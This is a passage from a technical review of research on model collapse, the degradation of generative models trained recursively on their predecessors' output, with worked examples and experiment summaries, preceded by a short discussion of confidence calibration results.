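The mathematics figures are slightly too favorable, because the researchers used the same test questions to choose which version of each model to report. The other rows, which do not have this problem, show that training on mathematics alone improved calibration on quite different subjects, although much less on SimpleQA. The ordinary model was almost certain of every SimpleQA answer. CALIBER lowered its mean confidence to 45% or less, but only 5% of its answers were right. The smaller, 7-billion-parameter model did somewhat better, with an ECE of 29.6 points.

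GPQA and TriviaQA were about equally hard for the larger model, yet its expected calibration error was more than four times as high on TriviaQA. So difficulty alone does not determine how well confidence learned in training transfers.

A low ECE on familiar questions proves little, as another method in the same comparison shows. When the larger model stated its confidence only before reasoning, its ECE on mathematics was just 2.3 points, but its AUROC was 0.51 because it stated roughly the same confidence every time. Its results on the other three tests all fit a mean confidence of about 80%, which was close to its 83% accuracy on mathematics but 76 points too high on SimpleQA.

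All these rewards require known correct answers. Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026) remove this requirement in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* by training a model's stated confidence towards its own P(True), which makes the method a form of self-training.

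## The first model collapse experiments, 2023 to 2024

In 2023 researchers began to ask what happens over several generations of recursive training, in which each model learns from its predecessor's output. The question mattered in practice because people were publishing more and more machine-written text on the web, where developers collect much of their training data. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) called the damage they found "model collapse". They posted a first version in May 2023, and Nature published the paper in July 2024.

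The experiments of this period used models or datasets that are small by the standards of late 2026. They measured how well models predicted real text, how realistic generated images looked and how varied the outputs remained. None measured calibration, so their results bear on overconfidence only indirectly.

### Three sources of error

Shumailov and colleagues trace model collapse to three kinds of error. They consider the main one to be statistical approximation error, which arises because training sets are finite. By chance, a finite set contains some things too often and leaves others out. This error disappears as the sample size approaches infinity.

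A model family too limited to represent the real data causes functional expressivity error. Suppose the real data form two clusters, centred on −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. A developer who fits a single bell curve gets one centred on 0, in the gap between the clusters. About 2% of the real data lie within 1 of zero, but the fitted curve puts 25% of its output there. More data cannot fix this. If there were no other errors, though, the damage would occur only once, because the next model would have to learn a single bell curve, which it can represent exactly.

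Imperfect training causes functional approximation error. This error can occur even with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, because the training procedure may be biased towards certain solutions or the loss function may reward the wrong thing.

In recursive training, each model learns its predecessor's errors along with the real patterns in the data, and adds errors of its own. These errors can partly cancel, but Shumailov and colleagues expect them to build up more often than not. They distinguish two stages. In early model collapse, a model starts to lose information about the tails of the distribution. In late model collapse, the models converge on a distribution that looks little like the original, often with much less variance.

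### How a counting model loses a rare word

The simplest language model estimates each word's probability by counting how often the word occurs in its training text. Such a model can represent any set of word frequencies, and its training is exact, so finite samples are the only source of error. Suppose a word makes up 1 in 1,000 words of the model's output, and the model writes 1,000 words for its successor to train on. The probability that the word is missing is

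(1 − 1/1,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.37

In that case, the successor gives the word a probability of zero and never writes it, so no later model can recover it.

The word's expected frequency doesn't change, because in the other 63% of cases it occurs 1.6 times on average, and the successor tends to overestimate it. Later generations can reverse an overestimate, but they can't recover the word once its count is zero. Shumailov and colleagues showed that the process ends with a single word repeated forever. The chance that a particular word is the one left equals its original share of the text, here 1 in 1,000.

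How long this takes depends on how common the word was to begin with. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, found that if a rare word occurs c times in the original text, the probability that it has vanished after k generations is close to

exp(−c · gₖ), where g₁ = 1 and gₖ₊₁ = 1 − exp(−gₖ)

For a large body of text, the formula gives these probabilities of losing a word:

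| Occurrences in the original text | After 1 generation | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% | 98% |
| 10 | below 0.01% | 18% | 82% |
| 100 | practically 0% | practically 0% | 14% |

The time a model takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred. The rarest words start to disappear immediately, while fairly common ones last for dozens of generations. Suresh and colleagues also tested models that predict each word from the few before it, producing a million tokens of Wikipedia-like text per generation. Their theory predicted the losses well.

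The same process would eventually make a counting model overconfident. Suppose the right answer to some kind of question is A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, and the first model answers in those proportions. After enough generations, its successors always give the same answer, with 100% confidence. There is a 60% chance that this answer is A, which makes them overconfident by 40 points, and a 40% chance that it is B, which makes them overconfident by 60 points. On average, they are overconfident by 48 points.

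Losing the tail alone has a much smaller effect on confidence. If a model drops rare words that together make up 5% of the text, the probability of every remaining word rises by a factor of 1/0.95, so 60% becomes about 63%. A model can therefore lose many rare words and still be almost calibrated on common ones.

### A Gaussian refitted to its own samples

The other standard example uses numbers from a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, which has only two parameters, a mean and a variance. Each generation draws n numbers from the current curve, calculates their mean and variance, and uses the results as the next curve. With the usual unbiased estimate, each new variance equals the old one multiplied by a random factor:

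new variance = old variance × χ²ₙ₋₁ / (n − 1)

Here χ²ₙ₋₁ (chi-squared) is the sum of n − 1 squared random draws from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The factor averages 1, so the expected variance never changes, but the variance itself goes to zero with probability 1.

A simpler factor shows how both can be true. Suppose the variance is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.5 each generation, with equal probability. After two generations, it is 2.25, 0.75, 0.75 or 0.25 times the original. The average is still 1, but three of the four results are below 1. After many generations, a few very large values keep the average at 1, while the variance shrinks in nearly every run.

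The chi-squared factor multiplies the typical variance by about exp(−1/(n − 1)) each generation. For n = 100, that is a 1% drop per generation, which leaves the typical variance at about 36% of its original value after 100 generations and 0.004% after 1,000.

The mean also drifts. The average of n samples differs from the current mean by a random error whose variance is the current variance divided by n. Each generation starts from the previous generation's estimate and adds a new error, so after t generations the expected squared distance from the original mean is t/n times the original variance.

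Shumailov and colleagues measured the total error by the squared Wasserstein-2 distance, which for two bell curves is

(difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)²

They proved that its expected value grows without limit. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Position* that this growth comes from the wandering mean, not from the variance, which collapses at the same time. The table gives the expected size of both terms for n = 100, as multiples of the original variance.

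| Generations | Difference in means | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 2.0 |

The term for standard deviations never exceeds 2. (Schaeffer and colleagues print it as tending to zero, which is a slip, but their conclusion holds.)

The growth of the average error is a poor guide to a single run. In a typical run, the variance shrinks and the mean moves in smaller and smaller steps until it practically stops, leaving a very narrow distribution centered away from the original mean. Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, proved that the distance settles at a finite value in almost every run. The average keeps growing because of increasingly rare runs in which the variance becomes enormous and the mean moves very far.

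The number of generations the variance takes to collapse is proportional to n, the number of samples per generation. With a million samples per generation, the typical variance takes about 700,000 generations to halve. Ott also showed that the variance need not vanish if the number of samples grows fast enough, for example by doubling each generation. So finite samples can remove rare words within a few generations, but in this simple model they narrow the whole distribution very slowly. When a large neural network deteriorates within ten generations, something else probably contributes, such as imperfect training or the way the network generates its output.

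Both examples assume that each model trains only on its immediate predecessor's output, which critics consider unrealistic because developers keep their old data. The Nature article originally misprinted this condition, and Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2025) corrected it in *Author Correction*.

### A small language model trained on its own text

Shumailov and colleagues used OPT-125M, a Meta model with 125 million parameters, for their language experiment. They fine-tuned the existing model because they judged training one from scratch too expensive.

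1. They fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, which they had cut into blocks of 64 tokens.
2. They gave the model every block in turn and had it predict the next 64 tokens. This produced an artificial dataset as large as the original.
3. They fine-tuned the next model on the artificial dataset and repeated the process for up to nine generations.

They ran each version of the experiment five times. Their main measure was perplexity on real test articles, which is the exponential of the average cross-entropy loss per token. A perplexity of 34 is the score a model would get if it always spread its probability evenly over 34 tokens, including the correct one. Perplexity can rise because a model's probabilities are badly calibrated or because its predictions are less informative, so a rise alone can't show which has happened.

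OPT-125M had a perplexity of 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on the real articles. One series of later models trained for five epochs, or passes through the data, without any of the original data. Shumailov and colleagues reported that perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. That is a large decline in performance, but these models still predicted Wikipedia text far better than OPT-125M had before any fine-tuning.

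The other series added a random 10% of the original data at every generation and trained for ten epochs. Its perplexity stayed at roughly 42 or below, which Shumailov and colleagues call minor degradation. Because the two series also differed in the number of epochs, the comparison does not isolate the benefit of the real data.

The damage eventually levelled off. Schaeffer and colleagues noted that in the 2023 version of the results, perplexity rose, partly recovered and then settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. Researchers use several definitions of collapse, and whether this result counts depends on the definition.

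Shumailov and colleagues used the first fine-tuned model to score the output of later ones. Over the generations, the models became more repetitive, and more of their output consisted of sequences to which the first model assigned high probability. They also acquired new errors, producing a long tail of sequences that the first model would almost never have generated.

One prompt was about who designed medieval English church towers. The first fine-tuned model continued with a passage on Revival architecture that dated the same church to both the 18th and the late 19th century. Generation 1 produced text about St. Peter's Basilica in Rome and another basilica of the same name in Buenos Aires. Generation 5 produced a list of languages, and generation 9 listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The jackrabbit output became famous, but the contradictory church dates show that the model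 was already weak when it had trained only on real text.

The way the text was generated probably caused part of the narrowing. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which kept the five most probable partial continuations at each step and output the most probable one at the end. Beam search favors probable text, so it tends to leave out rare wording even when the model has learned it. They did not run a comparison with ordinary random sampling.

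Other choices probably made the damage milder. Every prompt came from the real articles, even in the series that kept no original data for training. The researchers also used real validation text to choose the best model to build on.

The researchers tested whether repeated phrases caused the decline. When they penalised repetition, the models avoided it by producing worse continuations, and the models trained on those continuations performed even worse, with about double the perplexity of the original experiment.

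### Image generators and the preference for quality

Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, studied the same problem in image generators, which they trained from scratch at every generation. They named the condition Model Autophagy Disorder, or MAD, after mad cow disease, which spread when farmers fed cattle the remains of other cattle. They compared three loops:

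- In the fully synthetic loop, each model trains only on images from earlier models.
- In the synthetic augmentation loop, each model also trains on a fixed set of real images, the same ones every time.
- In the fresh data loop, each model also trains on new real images.

The main experiments used StyleGAN2, first trained on 70,000 photographs of faces shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels, and a diffusion model, first trained on 60,000 handwritten digits. A standard score called FID measured the overall distance between generated and real images (lower is better). The experiments measured quality by precision, the share of generated images that closely resemble real ones, and variety by recall, the share of real images that the generator's output covers.

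The word and Gaussian examples leave out people's usual preference for good pictures over varied ones. People act on this preference by keeping the best results or adjusting the generator to produce more typical images. Alemohammad and colleagues represent it by a number λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the generator samples normally, and at λ = 0 it produces only the most typical outputs.

For a Gaussian, a preference for quality over variety is modeled by multiplying the variance by λ before sampling each generation. With a modest preference, λ = 0.7, the expected variance falls to 17% of the original after five generations and 3% after ten. Sampling error alone, with n = 100, would reduce the variance much more slowly, typically leaving 90% after ten generations.

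The image generators behaved similarly. In the fully synthetic loop at λ = 1, quality and variety declined within five generations. A cross-hatched pattern, barely visible in the first model's faces, grew stronger with each generation. By the tenth generation, the handwritten digits were illegible, and the ten groups of digits had merged into one.

When the researchers set λ to 0.7 for faces and 0.5 for digits, precision rose, but recall fell even faster than before. In a run with λ = 0.8, the digits still looked real after ten generations, so someone judging them one at a time would not have noticed a problem. But the model was producing essentially one version of each digit, and recall was zero.

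Adding the original photographs slowed the decline in the synthetic augmentation loop but did not prevent it. In the faces experiment, each generation trained on the 70,000 real photographs plus 70,000 images from each earlier model, so real photographs made up a sixth of the data by generation six. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, FID doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off.

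The fresh data loop resembles the web most closely, and its results were the most encouraging. The models settled at a quality that depended on λ and the amounts of real and synthetic data, but not on the first model's quality. In one simulation, each generation fitted a 100-dimensional Gaussian to 100 new real samples and 900 synthetic ones. The models ended at the same distance from the true distribution whether the first model had trained on 100 real samples or 1,000.

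Some synthetic data even helped, because it carried information from real samples that earlier models had been trained on. But with λ below 1, synthetic data beyond a certain limit gave worse results than the new real samples alone, and more real data did not raise that limit. At λ = 1, any amount of synthetic data seemed to help. Alemohammad and colleagues tested this only for Gaussians and left open whether it holds for other models.

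"Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD" (2023) warned that, in a "doomsday scenario", model autophagy disorder could poison the data quality and diversity of the entire internet. Its results support a more limited conclusion. The models got steadily worse in training loops without new real data, but they did not keep getting worse when enough new real data was added.

### How lost tails reduce the value of more data

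A model that has lost only rare cases may look almost as good as before. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues argued in *A Tale of Tails* (2024) that the loss becomes serious when developers try to improve the next model by adding data. Developers rely on scaling laws, which describe the observed fall in a model's error as training data increases. The error is roughly proportional to T⁻ᶜ, where T is the number of training examples and c is a constant.

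Their basic model explains where such a law comes from. Suppose that knowledge consists of separate items, and that the item ranked i occurs with a probability proportional to i⁻ᵝ. Word frequencies follow a pattern of this kind. A learner answers correctly on every item it has seen at least once and fails on all others. More examples reveal rarer items, and the error is

error ≈ T^−(1 − 1/β)

With β = 1.5, which they used in their simulations, the exponent is −1/3, so halving the error takes eight times as many examples.

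Now let the examples come from a model that produces only the k most common items. However many examples the learner sees, it never meets the others, and the error becomes

error ≈ T^−(1 − 1/β) + k^−(β − 1)

The new term does not depend on T. The table compares the two formulas for β = 1.5 and k = 1,000, leaving out constant factors.

| Training examples | Error with real data | Error with synthetic data |
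|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.132 |
| 32,000 | 0.032 | 0.063 |
| 1 million | 0.010 | 0.042 |
| 1 billion | 0.001 | 0.033 |

Adding synthetic data hardly helps beyond about kᵝ examples, which is 32,000 here. At a thousand examples the two kinds of data look similar, so a small trial would not reveal the problem.

Several things can cut off the tail. A generator trained on T₀ examples learns only the most common items, about T₀^(1/β) of them, which is 10,000 items for a million examples. Users often cut the tail deliberately with top-p sampling, which allows only the most likely tokens that together make up a share p of the probability. A low temperature thins the tail without cutting it off, so the error falls more slowly instead of levelling off. At a temperature of 0.9, halving the error takes about ten times as many examples instead of eight.

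Each generation adds the same amount of error. If every model trains on a million examples, the error is 0.01 for the model trained on real data and about 0.06 five generations later.

The theory also shows that synthetic data can help when real data are scarce. A learner with 1,000 real examples has an error of 0.10. Adding a million synthetic ones lowers it to about 0.04, because the generator produces many common items that the small real sample missed.

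Even a small amount of real data can restore the scaling law. If a share π of the examples is real, the error levels off until there are about kᵝ/π examples, then starts to fall again. With 2% real data, it starts to fall again at about 1.6 million examples. From then on, the learner needs 50 times as many examples to reach the same error as it would with purely real data.

A developer could also buy data about the missing items, but that data has to start right at the cutoff. If the generator covers the 1,000 most common items and the new data cover only those beyond the 2,000th, the items in between still keep the error from falling.

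These results on mixtures hold exactly only when every question has one right answer. Ordinary text has many possible continuations, and a model trained on a mixture learns the mixture's probabilities. The difference between those probabilities and the real ones sets a lower limit on the error.

Dohmatob and colleagues tested the theory by training a small transformer to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. It learned new divisors in sudden bursts when trained on correct data, but when it was trained on data from an earlier model, its progress levelled off and it never learned some divisors.

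The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, which has 56 times as many parameters as OPT-125M, on 2.2 million passages from Wikipedia. The model was given the first 96 tokens of each passage and generated the last 32, which became the next model's training data. The first generated dataset was still useful for training, though less so than the real text, and the second was much less useful. The researchers had set top-p and the temperature to 0.9, which removed part of the distribution's tail by design. When they replaced a random 2% of the generated data with real text, most of the improvement from additional data returned, although more gradually than in the theory for questions with one right answer.

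## The dispute over whether collapse is inevitable, 2024 to 2026

Most of the early experiments either discarded older data at each generation or kept the total amount fixed, whereas developers usually keep their existing data and add to it. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) therefore compared replacement, where each model trains only on its predecessor's output, with accumulation, where each model trains on the original real data plus the output of every earlier model. They found that error kept growing under replacement but usually stayed bounded under accumulation. The dispute that followed was partly about mathematics and partly about what counts as collapse.

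### Why accumulation limits the error

Gerstgrasser and colleagues worked out the theory for linear regression. Each of T training examples has d features, and its label is a weighted sum of those features plus random noise with variance σ². The first model estimates the weights from real labels. It then relabels the same T inputs, adding fresh noise with the same variance, and the next model learns from the new labels.

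Leaving aside the noise in the test labels, the first model's expected squared error is

E₁ = σ²d / (T − d − 1)

Under replacement, every generation adds an independent error of this size to the one it inherits, so the error after n generations is n · E₁. Gerstgrasser and colleagues credit this result to Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe.

Under accumulation, the newest batch makes up only 1/i of the data at generation i. Its noise moves the estimated weights 1/i as far, and because the error is squared, it adds only 1/i² as much:

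Eₙ = E₁ · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) < (π²/6) · E₁ ≈ 1.64 · E₁

The table gives the error as a multiple of E₁. In the third column, each model trains only on its predecessor's output, but the amount of output grows to match the size of the accumulated pool. The last column gives the approximate error for a pool of the same size made up entirely of real data.

| Generation | Replacement | Replacement, growing amount | Accumulation | All real |
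|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 | 0.01 |

The third column shows that larger training sets account for only part of the benefit. When the data are purely synthetic and grow in proportion to the generation number, the error still increases without limit, though only logarithmically. The error would stay bounded if the amount of data grew with the square of the generation number, because each generation would again add 1/i². One proof in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) relies on this kind of faster-than-linear growth.

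The last column matters just as much for the later dispute. After ten generations of accumulation, the model has ten times as much data as the first model but 55% more error. Ten times as much real data would have reduced the error by about 90%. Accumulation prevents runaway decline in this setting, but it doesn't reduce error as a larger dataset usually would.

Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, extended the bound to a large family of standard statistical models.

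### Text, molecules and faces

Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested the idea on neural networks by training language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of simple children's stories. They trained a new model from scratch at each generation, and each model produced as much text as the original collection contained.

Under replacement, the loss on held-out stories rose for every model size and at both sampling temperatures, 0.3 and 1, but faster at 0.3. By the eighth generation, a 125-million-parameter model was writing non-words such as "possibilitant". Under accumulation, the loss stayed level or fell. Replacement with a growing amount of synthetic text slowed the deterioration but did not stop it, as in the regression.

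The experiment provides little evidence about human writing, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories. It tested whether models drift away from a narrow, synthetic starting dataset.

A diffusion model that generates the shapes of drug molecules gave similar results. Its test loss stayed roughly constant over eight generations under accumulation. Under replacement, most of the damage occurred in the first generation trained on synthetic data.

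Accumulation worked less well for variational autoencoders, a type of image generator, trained on photographs of celebrities' faces. The models eventually produced essentially one face under replacement. With accumulation, the error still rose each generation, though much more slowly. The faces continued to vary in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories disappeared. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also cite an experiment by Martínez and colleagues in which another kind of image generator, trained on a much smaller dataset, deteriorated quickly even though the data accumulated. The π²/6 bound therefore does not hold for every neural network.

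### Accumulation on a fixed budget

In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison in three settings that Shumailov and colleagues had used as evidence of collapse. In all three, performance collapsed under replacement but not under accumulation.

One setting was the Gaussian that is refitted to its own samples. With n samples per generation, Kazdan and colleagues proved that under accumulation the expected variance settles at

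original variance × sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

For n = 100, that is 98.4% of the original, compared with a typical 36% after 100 generations of replacement. The expected squared error of the mean rises from 1% of the original variance after the first fit to a limit of 1.64%, again a factor of π²/6.

They also fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on about 12,500 examples of instructions and responses. These models are far larger than the OPT-125M model used in the original experiment, but the outcome over ten generations was the same as in the smaller tests.

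The third setting was kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability on every data point and adds the bumps together. Accumulated synthetic points sometimes made the estimate better than one from real data alone, because they filled gaps between the real points. But with the simplest way of choosing the bumps' width, the error can still grow without limit as synthetic points accumulate, though very slowly.

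Under full accumulation, the hundredth model must train on 100 times as much data as the first. Kazdan and colleagues therefore tried a third regime, in which they kept all the data but trained each model on a random sample of fixed size. If every generation adds as much data as the original set contained, real data make up on average 10% of the tenth model's sample and 1% of the hundredth's.

They tested this regime in five settings, including linear regression and pretraining on TinyStories. The error was always higher than under full accumulation and lower than under replacement. It usually levelled off, and they describe the decline in performance as "slow and gradual rather than explosive". This finding is experimental, and no theorem comparable to the π²/6 bound supports it.

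They also found that a small amount of synthetic data lowered the error when real data were scarce, but any amount raised it when real data were plentiful.

### A small share that stops progress

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, asked a different question, which was whether a model trained on a mixture of real and synthetic data keeps improving as the dataset grows. They also started with linear regression. A share p of the training labels now comes from a wrong rule, whose answers differ from the true rule's by c² on average, measured as a squared difference. With many more examples than features, the error is approximately

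error ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²

The first term shrinks as the number of examples n grows, but the second doesn't. A regression on the mixture fits roughly the weighted average of the two rules, so its predictions lie a fraction p of the way from the true rule to the wrong one. Squaring that distance gives p²c².

The table shows the error for 100 features, with σ² = 1 and c² = 1.

| Training examples | All real | 1% synthetic | 10% synthetic |
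|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.010000 | 0.010100 | 0.020000 |
| 1 million | 0.000100 | 0.000200 | 0.010100 |
| 100 million | 0.000001 | 0.000101 | 0.010001 |

Dohmatob and colleagues call this strong model collapse and say that 1% synthetic data can be enough to cause it. In this example, compared with using only real data, 1% makes almost no difference to the error with 10,000 examples, doubles it with a million and multiplies it by about 100 with 100 million. The error never rises as the dataset grows, but the model stops improving. This is much milder than the gibberish many people associate with "collapse".

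Dohmatob and colleagues' experiments support parts of the theory. They trained small networks on handwritten digits and took the synthetic labels from another small network, with some noise added. As the synthetic share increased, adding data helped less and eventually not at all. They then trained GPT-2 models on mixtures of children's stories and synthetic versions from an earlier GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. Even moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed the improvement. They expected the improvement to stop eventually or become much slower, but the runs were too short to establish that.

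The effect of model size depended on the amount of training data. When GPT-2 models were trained only on synthetic stories, deeper models had a lower loss up to about 10 billion tokens, but shallower ones did better beyond about 30 billion. The theory predicts such a reversal. A model with more parameters than examples can be more robust to bad data, but with enough examples a larger model fits the generator's errors more closely.

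### Which assumptions separate the two results

The bound on accumulation and the theory of strong model collapse are compatible. Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked whether error stays bounded in later models compared with the first one. Dohmatob and colleagues compared a model trained on a mixture of real and synthetic data with one trained on the same amount of real data, and asked whether the error keeps falling. In the regression example, the error after ten generations of accumulation is 1.55, which is within the bound of 1.64 but about 15 times the error from a pool of the same size containing only real data.

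They also made different assumptions about the generator. In the formula for strong collapse, c² stays the same however large the dataset becomes, which fits a developer who keeps adding text from one finished model. But c² is the generator's error, so a better generator reduces it. A generator that learned the 100-feature rule from 10,000 real examples would have a c² of about 0.01 instead of 1, and a 1% share of its labels would add only about one millionth to the error.

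*Strong Model Collapse* itself contains a case in which the generator improves. Suppose each round trains a new generator on a large dataset, half real and half synthetic. A quarter of the previous generator's squared error carries over, because p² = 0.25. After five rounds, less than a thousandth of the original error remains, and more data reduces the error at the normal rate again.

Dohmatob and colleagues doubt that this method is practical, because it requires several rounds of training, a lot of real data and a reliable way to tell real data from synthetic. In their experiments, the method also did worse than training once on the real half alone. If the real share is close to zero, errors accumulate from round to round, much as they do under replacement.

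If a developer gives synthetic examples less weight than real ones, the best weight is close to zero once there is enough data, so discarding the synthetic examples would work about as well. This result assumes that the generator's error is fixed and that nobody checks its output. The second assumption no longer holds when a verifier selects the good outputs.

### Eight meanings of collapse

Schaeffer and colleagues annotated 28 papers by hand and found eight definitions of model collapse. Many of the papers gave no explicit definition, and some used several.

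One disagreement was over how to interpret a figure from Alemohammad and colleagues' experiments on generated faces. In the loop that kept the real photographs, the FID score (lower is better) doubled and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues counted this as a failure because the images had become worse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same curve as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse, because the score had stopped getting worse.

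The table compares the eight definitions with results from replacement and accumulation experiments. The accumulation column covers cases where no new real data is added after the first generation.

| Definition of collapse | Replacement | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|
| Error rises catastrophically | Yes, for generated faces | No, for small language models |
| Error is higher than with real data alone | Yes | Yes, in regression; no, for small language models |
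| Error grows without limit | Yes, in regression | No, in regression |
| Variance goes to zero | Yes, for Gaussians | No, for Gaussians |
| More data helps less than it should | Yes | Yes, in regression |
| Whole groups vanish or merge | Yes, for handwritten digits | Major features survived in faces |
| Rare cases vanish | Yes, for rare words | Glasses vanished from faces |
| Content appears that the real data would not produce | Yes, for OPT-125M | Largely untested |

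Most of the evidence in favour of accumulation concerns average error. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no work connecting the other definitions of collapse to whether developers replace or accumulate data, and they called this an important open question.

They also objected that researchers often prove collapse without saying how long it takes. In the counting model, the number of generations before only one word remains grows in proportion to the size of the training set. They estimated that, with about a quadrillion tokens of public text, people could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse. But total collapse is the most extreme outcome, and the rarest words start to disappear in the first generation.

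### One real example per generation

According to some later theory, collapse seems very easy to prevent. In *Lost in Retraining*, Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025) studied exponential families, a class of distributions that includes the Gaussian, the Poisson and the coin toss. In these distributions, a few averages contain all the information in the data about the parameters. For a coin toss, the share of heads is enough.

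Maximum likelihood, the usual way to fit such a model, makes the model's averages equal those of its training data. If the model then trains only on its own samples, its averages drift at random, with no tendency to return to their original values. The drift continues until the samples no longer vary, as when a model of coin flips produces only heads.

Jangjoo and colleagues proved that adding a single real example at each generation can prevent this, even if the number of synthetic examples M is enormous. One might expect the real example to be lost among the synthetic ones. But the random error from sampling is also small when M is large:

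1. In each generation, sampling moves an average by about 1/√M in a random direction.
2. The real example pulls it by about 1/M, always towards the truth.
3. Over M generations, random steps partly cancel and add up to a movement of about √M × 1/√M = 1.
4. The pulls all point the same way, so they add up to about M × 1/M = 1.

The pull is therefore strong enough to balance the drift for any large M.

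A model that avoids permanent collapse can still be inaccurate. Suppose the right answer to a question is A 60% of the time and B otherwise. With one real example per generation, Jangjoo and colleagues' formula implies that the model's probability for A averages 60% over the long run, but with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. In about 23% of generations, the model is badly overconfident, giving one of the two answers a probability above 90%. The standard deviation falls to 11 points with ten real examples per generation and to 3.5 points with 100.

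A single real example also does little to preserve rare cases. If a word makes up 1 in 1,000 words of real text, adding one real word per generation includes it only once every 1,000 generations on average, and its copies usually disappear soon afterwards.

Regularisation, which pulls the parameters towards values chosen in advance, can also prevent collapse in some of these models. However, a Poisson distribution with one common choice of regularisation still collapses unless the developer adds outside data.

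Jangjoo and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks have far more parameters than classical statistics assumes and behave very differently. Their proof also requires each model to fit its data as the theory prescribes and to sample from its full distribution. Language model developers often use low temperatures or top-p sampling instead. These methods favour common outputs in every generation, and one real example cannot offset that bias when M is large.

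### When nobody can tell which data are real

Text collected from the web mixes new human writing with model output, and developers can't reliably separate the two. Earlier guarantees against collapse did not cover this case well. Turgeman and Tirer (2026) note in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* that a result by Bertrand and colleagues requires a first model that is already close to the true distribution. A result by Barzilai and Shamir covers accumulated data, but for a fixed sample size it holds only up to a certain number of generations.

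Turgeman and Tirer fitted a Gaussian to an accumulating pool. A share α of each new batch comes from the latest model and the rest is new real data, but the fitting procedure treats all of it alike. They proved that the estimates converge to the true distribution exactly when this sum is infinite:

Σₜ (1 − αₜ) · (size of new batch / size of pool)

Each term is the share of the pool that is new real data. If the batches are equal in size, the new batch is about 1/t of the pool at generation t. If a constant share of each batch is real, even 1%, the sum is 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which is infinite, so the estimates converge.

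The error still converges to zero if the share of real data shrinks toward zero slowly enough. A decline in proportion to 1/ln t is slow enough, and leaves about 7% real data after a million generations. If the share falls in proportion to 1/√t, which leaves 0.1%, the error stays bounded but does not converge to zero.

This result differs from strong model collapse, in which a constant synthetic share stops the error from falling, because the generators again differ. Dohmatob and colleagues held the generator's error fixed. Here each generator learns from a pool that contains more and more real data, so its error shrinks too.

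Convergence can be too slow to be useful. When the synthetic share of each new batch, α, is less than half, the squared error of the mean falls at the same rate as with real data. When α is more than half, the error falls more slowly, in proportion to N^(−2(1 − α)), where N is the size of the pool.

| Synthetic share of each batch | Growth in the pool needed to halve the error |
|---|---|
| Below 50% | 2 times |
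| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 32 times |
| 99% | about 10¹⁵ times |

The error can also rise before it falls. In simulations that started with 20 real samples and added 10 per generation, the error first rose by 25% when 90% of each batch was synthetic, and by 62% when 99% was.

These rates show how much a developer could gain by identifying the real samples. In the same simulations, with a million samples and a synthetic share of 90% to 95%, discarding all synthetic samples would have helped about as much as having 1,000 times more data. When synthetic samples are a minority, the gain stays bounded however large the pool grows.

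Turgeman and Tirer also trained diffusion models on the CIFAR-10 photographs. When each new batch included some real photographs, every later generation had a better FID score than the first. Without new real photographs, no later generation improved on the first, but the score remained bounded. When the synthetic share was high, the score eventually stopped improving, which the Gaussian theory doesn't predict. They suggest that a larger model or better training might fix this, but the theory may also not fully apply to neural networks.

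### What happens to the tails

The counting model shows why accumulation helps rare cases. Suppose a word occurs once in 1,000 words of real text, and each generation produces 1,000 more words. Under replacement, the word has an 84% chance of vanishing within ten generations. Under accumulation it can't vanish, because the original text stays in the pool, but it can become rarer. There is about a 5% chance that ten generations add no further copy, which would reduce the word's share to 1 in 11,000.

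A fixed training budget weakens this protection. If the eleventh batch of text brings the pool to 11,000 words and the word has kept its original share, it occurs 11 times. A random sample of 1,000 words from the pool misses it about 35% of the time. When that happens, the current model will not learn the word, though a later one may because the word remains in the pool.

The sampling method matters even more. If top-p sampling excludes the word, no model writes it, and its share is certain to fall to an eleventh of the original after ten generations of accumulation. The π²/6 bound does not cover this case because it requires a generator's errors to be random and to average out. Gerstgrasser and colleagues sampled with some randomness in all their experiments and left open what happens when models always choose the most likely output.

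Counting rare cases can also miss the damage. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, trained image generators on small pictures of clothing and accessories, with bags as the rare category. Each model learned from a mixture of new real pictures and its predecessor's output, some of it altered with random noise. After six generations, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated pictures as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share.

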